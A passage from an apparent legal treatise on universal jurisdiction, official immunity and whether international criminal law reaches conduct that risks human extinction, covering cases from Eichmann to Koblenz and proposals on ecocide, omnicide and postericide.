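In May 1962 Israel's Supreme Court dismissed Eichmann's appeal. It accepted both Israel's connection to the victims and universal jurisdiction as grounds for trying him, but put more weight on universal jurisdiction, partly because his victims included Poles, Slovenes and Roma as well as Jews. It said Israel was acting as "a guardian of international law and an agent for its enforcement". Lawyers often cite the case as the leading precedent for universal jurisdiction. But it is weaker authority for a state with no connection to the victims, because the courts could also rely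 on Israel's connection to them. The judges also did not have to choose between rival claims to try him, since West Germany, the obvious alternative, had not requested his extradition.

### Pinochet

In October 1998 the London police arrested Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether he was immune as a former head of state and for which crimes Britain could extradite him to Spain. It first ruled against him but set that ruling aside because one of the judges had links with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. In March 1999 a new panel ruled by six votes to one that Pinochet had no immunity for torture under the Convention against Torture.

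The judges gave different reasons, but much of their reasoning depended on the Convention's definition of torture, which requires the involvement of a public official or someone acting in an official capacity. If former officials were immune for official acts, foreign courts could hardly ever convict anyone of torture, and the duty to prosecute would have little effect. Chile, Spain and the United Kingdom had all joined the Convention.

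The Lords' ruling in the Pinochet case excluded most of the charges because they concerned events before September 1988, when torture abroad became a crime under British law. Lord Millett would have gone further, because he thought customary law already gave English courts jurisdiction over torture of this kind. In March 2000 the home secretary let Pinochet return to Chile because of ill health. He died in 2006 without being convicted, but the case had shown that a former ruler could be arrested abroad.

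### The Arrest Warrant case

Belgium went further than Britain. Its laws of 1993 and 1999 let its courts hear cases of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide that had no link to Belgium, even if the suspect was abroad. In April 2000 a Belgian investigating judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited attacks on Tutsi in 1998. The Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. It first argued that Belgium lacked jurisdiction and had violated the minister's immunity, but later relied on immunity alone.

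In *Arrest Warrant* (2002), the Court held by thirteen votes to three that the warrant violated the immunity of a serving foreign minister, and by ten to six that Belgium must cancel it. The majority did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction over an absent foreigner.

Several judges addressed that question individually and were deeply divided. President Guillaume thought that piracy was the only true case of universal jurisdiction in customary law, and that no state could claim such jurisdiction over someone outside its territory. Judges Ranjeva and Rezek also rejected Belgium's claim.

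Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal disagreed, as did Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge appointed by Belgium. The first three would allow a state to act against an absent suspect, but only for the most heinous crimes. They would also require the state to respect immunities and first offer the case to the suspect's home country, and the prosecutor to be independent of the government.

The disagreement was largely about what to infer from a lack of practice. States had almost never used universal jurisdiction without some link to the case. Guillaume wanted a rule permitting it, while the three judges thought it was enough that no rule forbade it. Their view fits the *Lotus* judgment better, at least on the power to make conduct criminal. But a warrant for someone abroad is also a step towards enforcement, and the suspect may be unable to travel if other states circulate it, which is a reason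 to insist on the safeguards even if the warrant is lawful.

### Belgium and Spain retreat

Belgium's law had one early success in 2001, when a Brussels jury convicted two nuns, a professor and a businessman for their part in the Rwandan genocide. Complaints followed against far more powerful people, including the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon and the former US president George H. W. Bush. In June 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, suggested that American officials might stop attending NATO meetings in Brussels and said that the United States would oppose funding for NATO's new headquarters there. Belgium repealed the law that August. Its replacement generally requires the accused or the victim to be Belgian or live in Belgium, unless a treaty or customary international law obliges Belgium to prosecute.

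Spain narrowed its universal jurisdiction law in 2009 and again in 2014. In 2005 its courts had convicted Adolfo Scilingo, a former Argentine naval officer who had taken part in flights from which prisoners were thrown into the sea. The same year, its Constitutional Court held that a case about genocide in Guatemala did not need Spanish victims. In 2009 parliament began to require that cases have a link to Spain. In late 2013 judges ordered an arrest warrant for Jiang Zemin, China's former president, over Tibet, and the Chinese government protested. A new law passed in March 2014 limited most cases about genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes to suspects who were Spaniards, foreigners living in Spain, or foreigners present there whom Spain had refused to extradite.

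Neither country gave up universal jurisdiction entirely, and political pressure does not show that the broader laws were unlawful. But governments that had accepted the principle were clearly unwilling to bear all the consequences of applying it.

### The Koblenz trial

Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, in force since 2002, applies to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes even when they have no connection with Germany. Its best-known use was against Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel who had directed interrogations at a prison in Damascus. He left Syria in 2012 and reached Germany in 2014. In 2015 he told the Berlin police that he thought Syrian agents were following him, and what he told them about his career helped draw attention to him.

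The police arrested him in 2019. His trial in Koblenz opened in April 2020, and in January 2022 the court sentenced him to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity, including torture, 27 murders and sexual violence. A year earlier it had convicted a lower-ranking officer, Eyad al-Gharib, of helping to bring protesters to the prison.

The argument from safe havens fits this case almost perfectly. No other court was likely to try the suspect, because Syria's government would not prosecute its own torturers, Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China had vetoed a referral to that court in 2014. Unlike the Belgian judge in Yerodia's case, the Koblenz court also had the suspect and many of the witnesses in the country, because hundreds of thousands of Syrians had fled to Germany.

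### Present practice

Such trials are now fairly regular. The *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026), by the Geneva-based campaign group TRIAL International and its partners, counts at least 338 suspects in 2025, with prosecutions in 20 countries, 34 new cases and 23 convictions. These figures include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or victim, so they overstate the use of universal jurisdiction.

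The total number of cases is less certain. TRIAL International reports 86 in its announcement, while the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), a partner in the survey, reports 91 in its *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). The previous edition, FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025), covered 95 cases in 16 countries, with 36 new cases and 27 people convicted. The practice has therefore spread to more countries, but the figures do not show that it produces more trials.

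TRIAL International reports that Finland's conviction of a Russian for war crimes committed in eastern Ukraine in 2014 was the first for that conflict based on universal jurisdiction. In December 2025, a French court convicted Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese rebel leader and minister, of complicity in crimes against humanity. Thirty-five of the suspects in the survey are business people or companies. Unlike the International Criminal Court, some countries can prosecute companies. France has tried the cement maker Lafarge for financing terrorism in Syria, but that case did not need universal jurisdiction because Lafarge is French.

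The UN General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, has discussed universal jurisdiction since 2009. It did so again in October 2026, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) delivered its *Statement on universal jurisdiction to the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee* (2026). The UN lists written observations for that session from only five governments, those of Argentina, Guatemala, Malaysia, Qatar and Tunisia.

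Many governments accept the principle but disagree about its limits. Speaking for India, Mythili (2025), in *The scope and Application of the principle of Universal Jurisdiction*, described the crimes it covers as crimes against all. At the same session, the UAE Mission to the UN (2025) called it an important tool "when properly defined and applied". In an earlier debate, summarised in the United Nations' *Concluding Consideration of Universal Jurisdiction*, Senegal wanted states to use it only when the country with the closest link cannot or will not act. That would have allowed the Koblenz trial, but governments have not agreed on who decides whether the condition is met.

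### Immunity

Even a court with jurisdiction may have to drop a case because the suspect has immunity as an official of another state. There are two kinds:

| | Personal immunity | Functional immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | At least serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers | Anyone who acted for a state |
| What it covers | All acts, including private ones | Official acts only |
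| When it ends | When the person leaves office | It continues after office |
| Is there an exception for international crimes in foreign national courts? | No, according to the International Court of Justice | Disputed |

The *Arrest Warrant* judgment concerned personal immunity. The Court stressed that immunity does not mean impunity, because a minister can still face trial at home, before some international courts, or abroad if his state waives the immunity or after he leaves office. But it said that foreign courts could try a former minister for acts during his term only if those acts were private. Taken literally, this would protect most torturers, since they usually act for the state, and it is hard to reconcile with *Pinochet*.

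In July 2025 France's highest court ruled on both kinds of immunity on the same day. It refused functional immunity to Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank whom French judges suspected of complicity in crimes against humanity. But it cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in 2013, because he was still president, and so had personal immunity, when a French judge issued it in 2023. Assad had lost power by the time of the ruling, and French judges issued a new warrant that month. On this reasoning, Türkiye's 2025 arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, violated his personal immunity, regardless of the strength of the evidence.

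On 28 April 2026, the International Law Commission provisionally adopted an exception to functional immunity by recorded vote, according to its records. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) reports a vote of 23 to 4 with three abstentions, compared with 21 to 8 with one abstention in 2017. The Commission adopted the full set of draft articles on 15 May.

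The exception to immunity covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance, and the Commission added aggression, slavery and the slave trade this year. *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues that state practice is too thin to support even the original list. Most governments have taken no public position, and some may have done nothing because they think immunity still applies. The Commission had earlier left out aggression because a national court trying it would have to judge another state's conduct, and the essay finds no good answer to that concern.

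Evgeny Zagaynov, the Commission's Russian member, counted eight of 54 delegations that regarded the exception to officials' immunity as existing custom and fifteen that denied it was. Zagaynov opposes the exception, and Fedorov and his co-authors worked as his assistants, but the count still suggests that the rule is less settled than the Commission's vote implies. In October 2026 the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department rejected any exception to officials' immunity, according to РАПСИ's *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026).

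Courts in France, Germany and Switzerland have refused functional immunity for such crimes. Their decisions carry more weight than silence on the issue because the judges had to decide it. The exception has good support in European courts, but a defendant elsewhere could still reasonably contest it.

The officials who approved a training run past a safety limit would probably keep functional immunity unless their conduct amounted to one of the crimes on the Commission's list. Whether any existing crime covers endangering everyone is a separate question. The company's executives would have no such immunity unless they had acted for the state.

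### Presence, discretion and political cost

Some states require the suspect to be in the country before they investigate, others only for the trial. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the police had to investigate torture in Zimbabwe even though the suspects lived there, because the suspects might later visit South Africa and evidence could disappear in the meantime. Requiring presence only for the trial seems a sensible compromise, since an investigation restricts an absent person much less than a trial does, and a prosecutor who starts only when the suspect arrives may have too little evidence to hold him.

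Argentina went further in February 2025, when a court in Buenos Aires issued warrants for 25 people from Myanmar, including the military leader Min Aung Hlaing, over the attacks on the Rohingya. A lower court had refused to investigate, partly because Argentina had no connection with Myanmar. The appeal court reversed that decision after the International Criminal Court's prosecutor confirmed that his own investigation did not focus on genocide. The Argentine case may therefore fill that gap, but a trial still depends on getting custody of the suspects. Min Aung Hlaing was also Myanmar's acting president, so he may have had personal immunity.

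Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. German law lets them decline a case with no German link when the suspect is neither in the country nor expected there. In Britain, a private complainant could once obtain an arrest warrant directly from a magistrate. A magistrate issued one in 2009 for Tzipi Livni, a former Israeli foreign minister, who turned out not to be in the country. Since 2011 such warrants have needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who considers the evidence and the public interest. This requirement filters out hopeless complaints, but the state can also use it to block embarrassing ones.

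The political consequences can be serious, as Belgium and Spain discovered. The United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October 2026, and Akane says that nine of its eighteen judges are now under sanctions. A Moscow court had sentenced nine of the Court's officials in December 2025. These measures concern an international court, but a national judge who issued a warrant for an American or Russian official could fear similar treatment.

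### Does the law reach only the weak?

African governments have complained for years about European judges' cases against African officials. In 2006 a French judge issued warrants for nine associates of Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and in 2008 a Spanish judge indicted forty Rwandan officers. That year the African Union condemned what it called the abuse of universal jurisdiction, and Tanzania, acting for the African states, then brought the subject to the UN. When the International Law Commission voted on immunity in 2026, its Nicaraguan member, Carlos Argüello Gómez, similarly warned that, without safeguards, the exception to immunity could help states use universal jurisdiction for political ends, especially against officials of developing countries.

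The record partly supports the complaint that states apply universal jurisdiction selectively. Máximo Langer, in "The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction" (2011), found more than a thousand complaints or investigations but only 32 defendants who had stood trial. About three quarters of those tried were Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia. Langer argued that states pursue "low-cost" defendants, whose own governments will not do much to protect them. By contrast, German prosecutors twice declined to investigate Donald Rumsfeld over the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, the first time reasoning that it was for the United States to act.

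Supporters of universal jurisdiction concede much of this. TRIAL International writes that such cases have "only rarely" held the most powerful people to account, including members of Western armies. It also notes that Belgium, France and Germany had opened broad investigations into crimes in Syria and Ukraine but had announced none for Gaza.

Some of the imbalance has innocent causes. Germany tries Syrians partly because many Syrian suspects and witnesses live there, and Rwandan suspects had settled in Belgium and France. Universal jurisdiction is also no longer only a European practice. Senegal hosted Habré's trial, and Argentine courts have ordered an investigation into China's treatment of the Uyghurs. *The Potential Emergence of African Universal Jurisdiction Legislation to Address Atrocity Crimes* (Odongo, 2026) considers whether new African laws may follow. But the Argentine case is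 still far from a conviction, and Chinese officials are unlikely to travel to Argentina while it is open.

Selective enforcement is a poor defence for someone like Raslan. His victims suffered no less because other torturers went free, and acquitting him would not have helped those torturers' victims. Selectivity is a much stronger criticism of the system, because states justify universal jurisdiction by saying that these crimes concern everyone. Letting the home country's courts act first, as Senegal suggests, would reduce interference with weaker states, but it could also protect powerful states that open an inquiry and then let it lapse. Independent prosecutors would help more, though they cannot arrest a suspect who stays at home under his government's protection. Universal jurisdiction is therefore least useful against people in powerful states, who are also among those most able to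 put the whole world at risk.

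## Whether any existing crime covers endangering everyone

A court with universal jurisdiction still needs a crime to try. Suppose the director of a private laboratory runs a project that her staff give a one in twenty chance of killing everyone on earth. She believes their estimate and does not want anyone to die, but she goes ahead because success would make her rich. If everyone died, no court would be left to try her, so a prosecutor has only two outcomes to consider. The project may end safely, or it may kill a million people before someone stops it.

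The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines the main international crimes, and many countries have copied its definitions into their own law. The director would probably be innocent of all of them, even with a million people dead. The leader of a doomsday cult who wanted to kill everyone makes a useful comparison:

| Crime | Director, nobody dies | Director, a million die | Cult leader, a million die |
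|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | No | No | Probably not |
| Crime against humanity | No | No | Yes |
| War crime | Not outside an armed conflict | Not outside an armed conflict | Not outside an armed conflict |
| Treaty offence of handling nuclear material | Only if she used it without authority | Only if she used it without authority | Only if he used it without authority |
| Ordinary national crimes | Perhaps endangerment | Probably manslaughter | Murder |

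### Genocide

The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) repeats the Genocide Convention's definition, which requires an intent to destroy a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The director does not intend to destroy anyone, and although the cult leader intends to destroy humanity, humanity is not one of the protected groups. Human beings do not all share a nationality, ethnicity, race or religion, and the governments that wrote the Convention in 1948 deliberately kept the list closed.

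A prosecutor could reply that humanity consists of protected groups. Anyone who means to kill everybody means to kill every Rohingya and every Catholic, so she could charge the cult leader with a separate genocide of each group. The obstacle is the phrase "as such" in the definition of genocide. In *Niyitegeka* (2004), the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda took it to mean that the killer must attack people because they belong to the group, though he may have other motives as well. The cult leader would kill a Rohingya woman for being human, whatever group she belonged to. A court could read the phrase more loosely and require only that he want each group to disappear. But he would then be guilty of thousands of genocides at once, and the term "genocide" would no longer distinguish attacks on particular peoples, so the stricter reading is more convincing.

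Danger to a group plays a part in the law of genocide. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a guide that its member states adopted, the killing must either belong to a pattern of similar acts against the group or be conduct that "could itself effect" the group's destruction. Releasing one vial of a pathogen might meet the second condition. In 2009, judges considering a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, wrote that genocide is complete only when the conduct presents a "concrete threat" to the group's existence, according to a commentary from the Case Matrix Network. But a prosecutor must still prove genocidal intent as well as this danger.

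### Crimes against humanity

Crimes against humanity look more promising, because the victims need not belong to any particular group. The Statute covers acts such as murder and extermination when they form part of a widespread or systematic "attack directed against any civilian population". The attack must follow the policy of a state or an organisation, and the accused must know of the attack.

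The people of the whole world could presumably count as a civilian population. The attack need not be military, but it must involve repeated acts from the list. If the project ends safely, no such acts have occurred, so there has been no attack. If it kills a million people, the number of deaths is sufficient, but the director did not target the people who died. International judges have held that civilians must be the main target of the attack, not incidental victims.

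The policy requirement leads to the same result. A company can probably be an "organisation" for this purpose. When judges authorised an investigation in 2010 into Kenya's post-election violence, the majority thought that any group capable of such an attack could qualify, though Judge Kaul would have required something resembling a state. But the policy must be to attack civilians, and the *Elements* also require the state or organisation to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. The laboratory's policy is to finish its project, not to attack civilians. Officials who let the project go ahead are equally hard to convict. In exceptional cases a deliberate failure to act can amount to a policy if it is consciously aimed at encouraging an attack, but a court may not infer such a policy solely from government inaction.

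The director's state of mind is a further obstacle. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007 a panel of the Court's judges thought that foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it could be enough. Another panel rejected that view in 2009, and the appeals judges have since required virtual certainty. A one-in-twenty chance falls far short of that. In law, then, a man who plants a bomb that he knows will kill one person intends that death, but the director intends no deaths even though she accepts an expected toll of 400 million, a twentieth of the world's population.

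Some national courts could find intent more easily. Under German law, a person can be held to intend a death if he considers it possible and accepts it, and German courts can apply this rule to international crimes too. Under this rule, the director might have intended the million deaths, unless she seriously trusted that the project would go well. Even so, a German court could not convict her of a crime against humanity, because she did not attack a civilian population.

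The cult leader fits the definition much better. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an organisation with a policy of killing civilians. A court could convict the leaders of a similar sect if they killed thousands while trying to kill everyone. The Statute also covers attempts, where someone takes a substantial step towards a crime but is stopped by something beyond his control. A person can therefore be punished for some harm that never happened, but only if he intended it. A biologist who acted alone would not be guilty of a crime against humanity, because he would not be carrying out the policy of a state or organisation.

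The Statute's list of acts ends with "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. Prosecutors use this clause for forms of cruelty that the drafters did not name. *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (Lane, Liniova and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the clause, or creating a separate crime, to punish the deliberate destruction of power stations, hospitals and homes in wars such as those in Ukraine and Gaza. The proposed crime would not cover the director, since she does not set out to destroy anything.

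Lane and colleagues take as their model the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which recognised forced marriage as an inhumane act. The comparison shows how far the clause can extend. The judges gave a new name to suffering that armed groups had already inflicted on women during an attack on civilians. If the director's project ends safely, nobody will have suffered, except perhaps from fear.

### War, weapons and ordinary endangerment

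War crimes require an armed conflict, so they would not normally apply to a laboratory. But some of them show that governments can criminalise danger. It is a war crime to carry out an unjustified scientific experiment on a prisoner if it kills him or seriously endangers his health. A commander also commits a war crime by launching an attack that he knows will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians or the environment, even if the harm does not occur. Knowing only that it might occur is not enough.

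The Statute bans the use of poison, gas and, since a 2017 amendment, biological weapons. It does not mention nuclear weapons, so a commander who used one would be guilty only if he broke a more general rule, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

Weapons treaties apply at an earlier stage, because they prohibit making or keeping dangerous things before anyone uses them. Each party to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals anywhere, to develop or stockpile chemical weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or keeping dangerous agents, but only in types and quantities with no peaceful justification. A director growing a virus to make a vaccine could usually rely on that exception, no matter how careless she was.

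The closest existing offence to the director's conduct is in the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. A person commits it by deliberately handling nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes death or serious injury, or is likely to. The offender need not want anyone to die. Parties must extradite or prosecute suspects, as under the Convention against Torture. The offence would not apply if the director had a government licence or used some other technology, and a one-in-twenty chance of death might not count as "likely". Still, the convention shows that states can agree to make endangerment an international offence. By contrast, the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires an intention to kill, injure, cause serious damage or coerce someone.

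Many countries also have a general offence of endangerment. In France, a person who exposes others to an immediate risk of death by deliberately breaking a specific safety rule can go to prison for a year. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, reckless endangerment is a minor offence. These laws might well apply to the director in her own country.

States do not have universal jurisdiction over such offences, but they might not need it. A project that endangers everyone endangers French citizens in France, so a French prosecutor could try to base jurisdiction on where the people at risk live, or on their nationality. A prosecutor in any other country could make the same argument. Courts would probably hesitate to accept it if the danger had left no trace, and few governments would extradite someone for an offence with a maximum sentence of one year.

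### Why judges cannot fill the gap

Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges from treating the director's conduct as equivalent to a crime against humanity, even if they find this result absurd. The court may convict people only of what was already a crime when they did it. Judges must read the definitions strictly, may not extend them by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Human rights treaties impose a similar ban on retroactive punishment by national courts. The rule gives people fair warning and stops governments from inventing crimes to use against their enemies.

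The rule against retroactive criminal law does not stop courts from developing the law altogether. Lane and colleagues cite *Katanga* (2014), a judgment of the International Criminal Court, for the view that a court may convict someone of an act that has never been prosecuted before, provided he could have foreseen that it was criminal. Critics of the Nuremberg trials complained that crimes against humanity were new law. The usual answer is that murder and enslavement were already crimes almost everywhere, so the defendants could hardly claim to be surprised that their acts were criminal.

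The director would have better grounds for that claim. Endangering people without hurting them is generally a minor crime, where it is a crime at all. She could be guilty of an international crime only if states created one covering such conduct before she acted.

### Omnicide and postericide

One proposal is to make *omnicide*, the intentional destruction of humanity, a new crime with its own convention. The reasons given are that omnicide differs from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and that new technologies could soon enable many states and private groups to cause extinction.

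A crime of omnicide would cover the lone biologist, which is an improvement. But nobody could prosecute the completed crime, so it would be useful only if it extended to attempts, preparation and perhaps possession of the means. Even then it would not cover the director, because she hopes that everyone will live. To cover her, the definition would have to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason.

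In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon makes a different proposal, for a crime called *postericide*. People would commit it by systematically acting in a way "fit to bring about near human extinction", whether they intended that result or were reckless about it. The definition refers to near extinction, so there could be survivors to hold a trial, and conduct can meet it even if the disaster never happens. McKinnon means the crime to protect future people as well as those now alive.

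This proposal best fits the director, whose conduct is plainly reckless. It remains unclear whether one chance in twenty makes a project "fit" to cause near extinction, and whether one in a million would. A workable version would need a minimum probability or some other way to decide which risks count.

### Ecocide

Ecocide has made much more political progress. In June 2021 a panel of jurists led by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow defined it as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. An act is "wanton" if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Including wanton acts would let a court convict someone whose government had approved the activity.

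The panel's definition already covers risk, because a person commits the crime by acting with that knowledge, whether or not the damage follows. It would still be hard to use against the director, for two reasons. First, a one in twenty chance is probably not a "substantial likelihood", so the definition would have to accept a smaller chance when the possible harm is worse. Second, the damage must be to the environment. The panel counted grave effects on human life when judging how severe the damage is, but a disease that killed only people might leave the rest of nature better off. In a policy brief, Bertram describes the aim of the later amendment as protecting the natural environment, an interest that international criminal law has mostly neglected.

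Kate Mackintosh, the panel's deputy co-chair, links the crime to universal jurisdiction in *200 Words to Save the Planet* (2021). She argues that severe environmental damage in one country can affect people across the globe, which is a reason to let courts in other countries deal with it. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a risk of extinction.

On 9 September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding the panel's definition to the Rome Statute, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo later supported them. Vanuatu said the crime should apply in peacetime as well as in armed conflict. The proposal went to the Working Group on Amendments and was still a proposal in November 2026. The group works slowly. According to a report by the ICC Assembly of States Parties, in 2024 the group was also considering amendments that the Assembly had referred to it in 2009, including Mexico's proposal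 to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime.

If the members cannot reach consensus, the amendment needs votes from two thirds of them, as MacDougall (2019) explains. With 125 members, that means 84 votes. The new crime would then apply only to members that ratified it, so a member could protect its own laboratories by not ratifying it.

Some countries are already adopting their own ecocide laws. Belgium's came into force on 1 September 2026, and two weeks later Croatia's government sent a similar bill to parliament, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. But Belgium's offence requires that the act cause serious damage, so it lacks the feature of the panel's definition that matters most for risk, which is that the damage need not occur.

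### Vagueness, research and dilution

Lawyers disagree about whether the ecocide definition is too broad and vague, and whether it suits a court designed around harm to people, points debated in *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026). Vagueness is a worse problem for a crime about extinction, because nobody can measure the risk from a new technology with much confidence. If the director's staff estimate the risk at one in twenty and outside experts estimate it at one in a million, a jury has little basis for choosing between them. It would be better to copy the French offence and punish people for knowingly breaking a specific safety limit. The prosecutor would then have to prove the breach rather than the probability of extinction.

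A broad crime could also deter scientists from useful work, including work that makes everyone safer. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. If guilt depended on what people knew, the law could discourage such checks, because a director who never asked for an estimate could say she knew of no risk. Lawmakers could require an independent assessment, treat a deliberate failure to obtain one as reckless, and protect scientists who follow its advice. That would probably deter careless projects more than careful ones, though the assessors would have to be independent of both the laboratory and its government.

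The dilution objection is that genocide and crimes against humanity are names for the worst things people have done to one another. Survivors might reasonably resent a law that put the director in the same class as the men who attacked them, when her project had hurt nobody. Her defenders could add that criminal law punishes dangerous driving less than murder. The fact that extinction would be worse than any past atrocity does not answer the objection, because she risked extinction but it did not happen.

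A separate offence with its own name and lower sentences would avoid most of this difficulty. It would not automatically carry universal jurisdiction under customary law, so the states that created it would have to agree to prosecute or extradite suspects, as states have done for offences involving nuclear material.

### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

Governments are already negotiating a treaty that will contain such a promise. Crimes against humanity, unlike genocide, have no general convention of their own. The International Law Commission's 2019 draft would oblige the parties to make these crimes punishable under national law and to prosecute or extradite suspects. A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Committee* page. The treaty conference is due in 2028 and 2029.

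The draft does not cover the director. The Commission took its definition from the Rome Statute with three changes, according to the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), and kept the requirements of an attack and a policy. Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments for the text that the conference will use. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counts 64 documents from 62 states and other entities. Most of the proposed changes to the definition would add acts, such as forced marriage, the slave trade, gender apartheid and starvation. Raman mentions no proposal about endangering humanity.

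States could still add crimes to the proposed crimes against humanity treaty. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* reported that Germany and Liechtenstein seemed to resist any new crimes at the January meeting. Yet by the April deadline, Germany was proposing to add forced marriage and the slave trade. Raman thinks governments add crimes readily because this only gives their own prosecutors more offences to charge. They were much less willing to accept outside supervision, and only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted provisions for a monitoring body.

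Nine states led by Belgium want to remove the draft's opt-out from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. Removing it would let a party sue any other party without being injured itself, as The Gambia did when it sued Myanmar. Israel objects that this would undermine the principle of consent.

The closest proposal to a crime of global endangerment concerns the environment. In a statement to the January meeting, the International Union for Conservation of Nature asked governments to add severe destruction of nature "as the means of" harming a civilian population (IUCN, 2026). In *Criminalising Catastrophe*, Mehta (2026) praises the aim of this proposal and a related one from ABILA, but argues that both inherit the limits of the Rome Statute. For the director, the decisive limit is that someone must still use the destruction to attack civilians.

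In 1986, the official in charge of an earlier Commission project proposed a much broader definition of crimes against humanity, according to Just Security. It would have included "any serious breach of an international obligation of essential importance" for protecting the human environment, even without an attack, a victim or actual damage. Most of the Commission's members supported the idea, but its drafters moved it into a separate article in 1991, and the Commission later abandoned that article.

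A similar clause about human survival could cover officials who let a project exceed a limit set by treaty. It would need extra wording to cover the director, because the treaty would bind her government, not her. It would have no effect until states had agreed on such a limit. Governments may still propose amendments during the negotiations, but they would have to overcome the same reluctance that defeated the environmental version.

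## Breach, proof and remedy when no victim can be named

A state that sues over a danger to everyone can have standing before a court with jurisdiction and still lose because the harm has not happened yet. It must show that the other state has already breached a duty, and the International Court of Justice has been inconsistent about when mishandling a risk counts as a breach.

### Waiting for the event

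International law has no general rule that conduct must cause damage to count as a breach. The International Law Commission (2007) gives the example of a treaty whose parties promise to enact the same law. A party that fails to enact it has breached the treaty, even if no other party can point to a loss. A state can also commit a breach without intending harm, unless intent is part of the definition of the breach, as it is for genocide.

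Duties to prevent an event are more difficult because, under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, the breach "occurs when the event occurs". The Court applied this rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. It held in paragraph 431 that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But a state that does nothing is responsible only if someone then commits genocide.

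Genocide did occur at Srebrenica, but Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, notes that the judges found Serbia in breach only of its duties to prevent and punish, by twelve votes to three. Even then, the standard was fairly lenient, because, as Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, the Court held that only manifest breaches of the duty to prevent make a state responsible.

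Preparing to break a rule is usually not a breach. In the early 1990s Czechoslovakia built works to divert the Danube, and Hungary said this violated a treaty between them. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that building the works was not wrongful, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned them. The breach came when it dammed the river in October 1992. In some national legal systems, a party to a contract can sue as soon as the other side definitively refuses to perform. The International Law Commission found no equivalent in international law, though it accepted that preparations may amount to a breach if they "predetermine the final decision to be taken".

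If this rule governed a duty to prevent human extinction, no state could ever bring a claim, because the duty would not be breached until extinction occurred, when no claimant, defendant or court would remain.

This problem has two partial solutions. First, the duty can be to prevent an event that comes before the disaster. If a treaty obliges governments to stop laboratories from growing a certain virus, a government is in breach once a laboratory grows it, whether or not the virus escapes. Second, a state can go to court before any breach if it disagrees with another state about what a treaty requires, because many compromissory clauses cover disputes about interpretation. The court could then rule on what the duty to prevent currently requires, which is useful if the defendant is willing to comply.

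### Carelessness as the breach

A more general solution is a duty that a state breaches by its own carelessness. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) contains the fullest recent statement of such a duty. The standard is due diligence, so a state must use all the means at its disposal to try to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court listed what this involves:

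- making rules for public and private operators, and enforcing them
- seeking out the scientific information needed to judge the risk
- assessing the risks of planned activities in advance
- notifying and consulting other states where necessary
- taking precautions when the science is uncertain

The standard becomes stricter as the harm becomes more likely and more serious, and the Court called it "stringent" for the climate. It is also stricter for states with greater resources and technical ability, so a poor country that could not obtain or act on the relevant science may have an excuse that a rich one lacks.

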